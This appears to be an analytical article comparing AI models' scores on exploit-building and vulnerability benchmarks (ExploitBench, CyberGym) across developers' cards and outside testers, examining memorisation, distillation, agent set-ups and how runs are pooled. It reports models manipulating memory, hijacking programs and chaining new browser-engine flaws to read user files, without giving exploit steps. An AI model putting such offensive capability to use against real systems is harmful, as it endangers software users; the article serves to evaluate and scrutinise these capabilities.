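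This matters particularly for CyberGym, because all the vulnerabilities it uses come from open-source projects. Z.ai's precautions against looking up answers cannot remove what GLM-5.3 remembers of the repaired code. ExploitBench gives every model the patch, so remembering it is no advantage, although remembering a published exploit would be. At least one of Mythos Preview's exploits was not simply recalled. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of ExploitBench's creators, who knew of no public information on the technique that exploit used.

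Exploit building also requires skills that ordinary programming rarely uses. Lee and Brumley found that several publicly available models could use one type of flaw in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in browsers, to manipulate memory inside V8's sandbox. The code involved in those flaws is compact and fairly self-contained. Only GPT-5.5 went on to hijack the program, using just one of the flaws. None of the publicly available models managed to manipulate memory using flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code as it runs. To exploit those flaws, a model must work out how several rounds of optimisation interact and when each happens.

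The three open-weight models in that study rarely got further than triggering a flaw. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 triggered 13 of the 41 flaws but built tools for manipulating the engine's memory on only three. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 and MiniMax's M2.7 triggered six, but neither built such tools for any of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro built them for 16 flaws. Yet in DeepSeek's V4 report, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

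Closed models show the same sudden gains at the exploit stage. On CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 scored 79% and Mythos Preview about 90%. But when Cheng and colleagues ran a two-hour ExploitGym test with the targets' extra defences switched off, Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157. A jump this large is hard to dismiss, even though Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which had cited this ability as a reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

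Developers can deliberately raise or lower a model's cyber skill. Z.ai raised it in GLM-5.3 through later training alone, while Moonshot tried to lower it in Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model scored 81.0% on a private exploit test, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without that aim. This comparison is the closest thing available to an experiment. Most of the cyber skill remained, which suggests that it comes largely from general ability or coding, but a coding score would not have shown the 9.5-point drop.

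The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at exploits comes from distillation, because Anthropic's filters would have kept most exploit work out of the copied answers. It adds that the government testers switched off the American models' outer filters, so they measured K3 against skills that would have been hard to copy through a public service.

Distillation could explain why K3 does well at triggering flaws but badly at exploiting them. A simpler possible explanation is that triggering a known flaw resembles ordinary debugging, while exploiting it does not. Distillation also can't explain why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 swap places between coding and puzzles, unless one of those companies distilled the other's model. Differences in training data and the demands specific to exploit work explain more of the evidence.

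### Studies of the correlation

Published measurements of correlations between benchmarks mostly leave out cyber. Epoch AI calculated an average rank correlation, a measure of how similarly two benchmarks order the models, of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks. Under simple statistical assumptions, two benchmarks with that correlation would rank two randomly chosen models in the same order about three times in four. They would do so less often for models of similar strength, which are usually the ones readers want to compare.

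Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, so the result doesn't show how coding scores relate to cyber scores specifically. It also found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. If the categories captured separate skills, the correlation should be higher within a category than between categories. Epoch AI cautions that each estimate relies on relatively few observations.

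Epoch AI's separate cyber index can show whether a particular model is better or worse at cyber work than its general ability suggests. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in one domain and 155 overall performs in that domain like a typical model with an overall score of 160. But because the method scales every domain to the general index, it cannot show whether cyber skill is growing faster or slower than general ability.

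The estimated lags also do not show that open-weight models are consistently further behind closed models in cyber than in general capability. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026. Barry's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag in cyber comes to four to six months when measured between release dates. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than overall.

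*TOSSS* (2026) compares coding and security more directly, though it tests a defensive skill. A model sees two pieces of code and has to choose the secure one, so guessing would score about 0.5. On C and C++ without a hint, Mistral's coding model Codestral scored 0.680, while the larger, general-purpose Mistral Large scored 0.480. Training for code may have helped Codestral, but it still scored below the average of 0.756 for all tested models.

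### Z.ai's exploit scores and the government's

Outside tests can also show whether developers' own cyber figures are reliable. At first sight, Z.ai's ExploitBench figures pass easily.

| Model | CAISI alone | Other outside figure | Z.ai's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 24.4% (UK AISI and CAISI) | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2% (UK AISI and CAISI) | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | – | 40.0% |
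| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 59.7% or 61.9% (benchmark leaderboard) | – |

Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and K3 match those of UK AISI and CAISI to the decimal, which would rarely happen with separate test runs. Z.ai probably copied the scores. If so, the match is evidence that Z.ai quoted them accurately, but we can't use it to judge Z.ai's own testing.

CAISI's set-up may produce slightly lower scores in general, so its lower score for GLM-5.2 is not evidence that Z.ai inflated its own figure. CAISI rewrote the benchmark to run in Inspect, AISI's testing framework, and its scores for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are also two to five points below the other figures. Mythos Preview has two scores on Lee and Brumley's benchmark leaderboard, one with automatic reminders and one without.

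The way testers combine repeated runs can make a bigger difference. Epoch AI says the leaderboard's main score is the average share of flags a model captures per run. Z.ai instead pooled GLM-5.3's flags from three runs. If a model captures 5, 5 and 9 of the 16 flags on one flaw, and the third run's flags include all those from the first two, its average is 40% and its pooled score is 56%.

The institutes do not state how they combined their runs for K3 and GLM-5.2. If they averaged them, Z.ai's table exaggerates GLM-5.3's lead.

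Z.ai also ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code instead of the benchmark's standard agent. Such a change can improve results. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding tool, it built engine primitives on 20 flaws, up from 13, at about a fifth of the cost. Some of GLM-5.3's gain over GLM-5.2 may come from a better agent and more generous scoring.

Most of the gain is probably real. Fasano and colleagues found GLM-5.3 about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete exploits on the same benchmark, and CAISI also ranked it first among open-weight models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in a separate Anthropic test of 100 randomly chosen tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program on four and GLM-5.2 on none. That difference could be chance, but it also suggests a real gain. Kumari also reports that GLM-5.3, working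 with Anthropic's researchers, found previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read a user's files.

A model's success rate on the same benchmark can vary considerably between studies. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built complete exploits in 56 of 410 runs, or 14%. In Lee and Brumley's earlier study, it did so on 18 flaws, with a median of two successes in three runs, which implies a rate of at least 23%. The two sets of runs probably used different budgets or agents. GLM-5.3's 12% is therefore best compared with the 14% from the same test.

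Z.ai's card has no result for long attacks across several machines, where GLM-5.3 looks weaker. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

### Fireworks' test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813

The largest disagreement concerns DeepSeek. NVIDIA's copy of DeepSeek's results gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 a CyberGym score of 83.3%. The same model scored 53.7% in Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics*, an article by a company that sells access to hosted models. Fireworks also tested three other models, all of which scored lower than in developers' tables:

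| Model | CyberGym score in developers' tables | Fireworks' score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 83.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 78% | 5.9% |

Fireworks made the task harder by also requiring a patch, whereas the standard CyberGym test ends when the model triggers the flaw. The extra step explains little of the drop in DeepSeek V4-Pro's score, because the model patched 94.7% of the flaws it triggered. Without the patching step, its score would have been about 57%.

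The choice of tasks cannot explain the rest. The scores in the table cover 697 tasks on which all four models had valid runs. V4-Pro had results for 920 of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks and solved 462 of them, or 50.2%. Even if it had solved every task that Fireworks left out, its score would have been only about 70%.

The remaining difference must come mostly from how the two companies ran the model. DeepSeek used its own agent with reasoning at the maximum setting. Fireworks' runs averaged 89 turns and 25 minutes per task, and the company says better prompts and a better agent could fix V4-Pro's failures to trigger flaws. Of the 697 tasks, 596 (86%) were solved by at least one of the four models, so most were solvable in Fireworks' set-up. DeepSeek's score may accurately measure what V4-Pro can do with an agent built for it, but a user with another agent should expect weaker results.

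Opus 4.8's score of 5.9% has a different main cause: most of its runs never produced a triggering input for Fireworks to check. Only 70 of 697 runs got that far, and about 41 of those succeeded. That 59% success rate is slightly above V4-Pro's 55% among runs that reached the same stage, although the 70 may have been easier tasks. Fireworks reports that safeguards prevented it from testing the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, whereas V4-Pro refused none of 840 tasks.

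Fireworks AI sells V4-Pro, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise refusals and cost, and to count Opus's blocked runs as failures. It concludes that open models are the best option for security work because closed ones may refuse. But it has no reason to make V4-Pro look weak, so its commercial interest cannot explain why it scored the model 30 points lower than DeepSeek did. Fireworks also hosts K3, which makes its comparison of V4-Pro with K3 more credible than its comparison with closed models.

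DeepSeek's table puts V4-Pro three points ahead of K3 on CyberGym, but Fireworks found K3 almost 15 points ahead on the same 697 tasks, a gap far too large to be chance. DeepSeek may have tuned its agent to V4-Pro, or Fireworks' agent may suit K3. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models, found that a tester's choices can affect scores and comparisons even on simpler tests such as multiple-choice questions. An agent test involves many more such choices, so a three-point lead is too small to show which model is better when the scores come from different set-ups.
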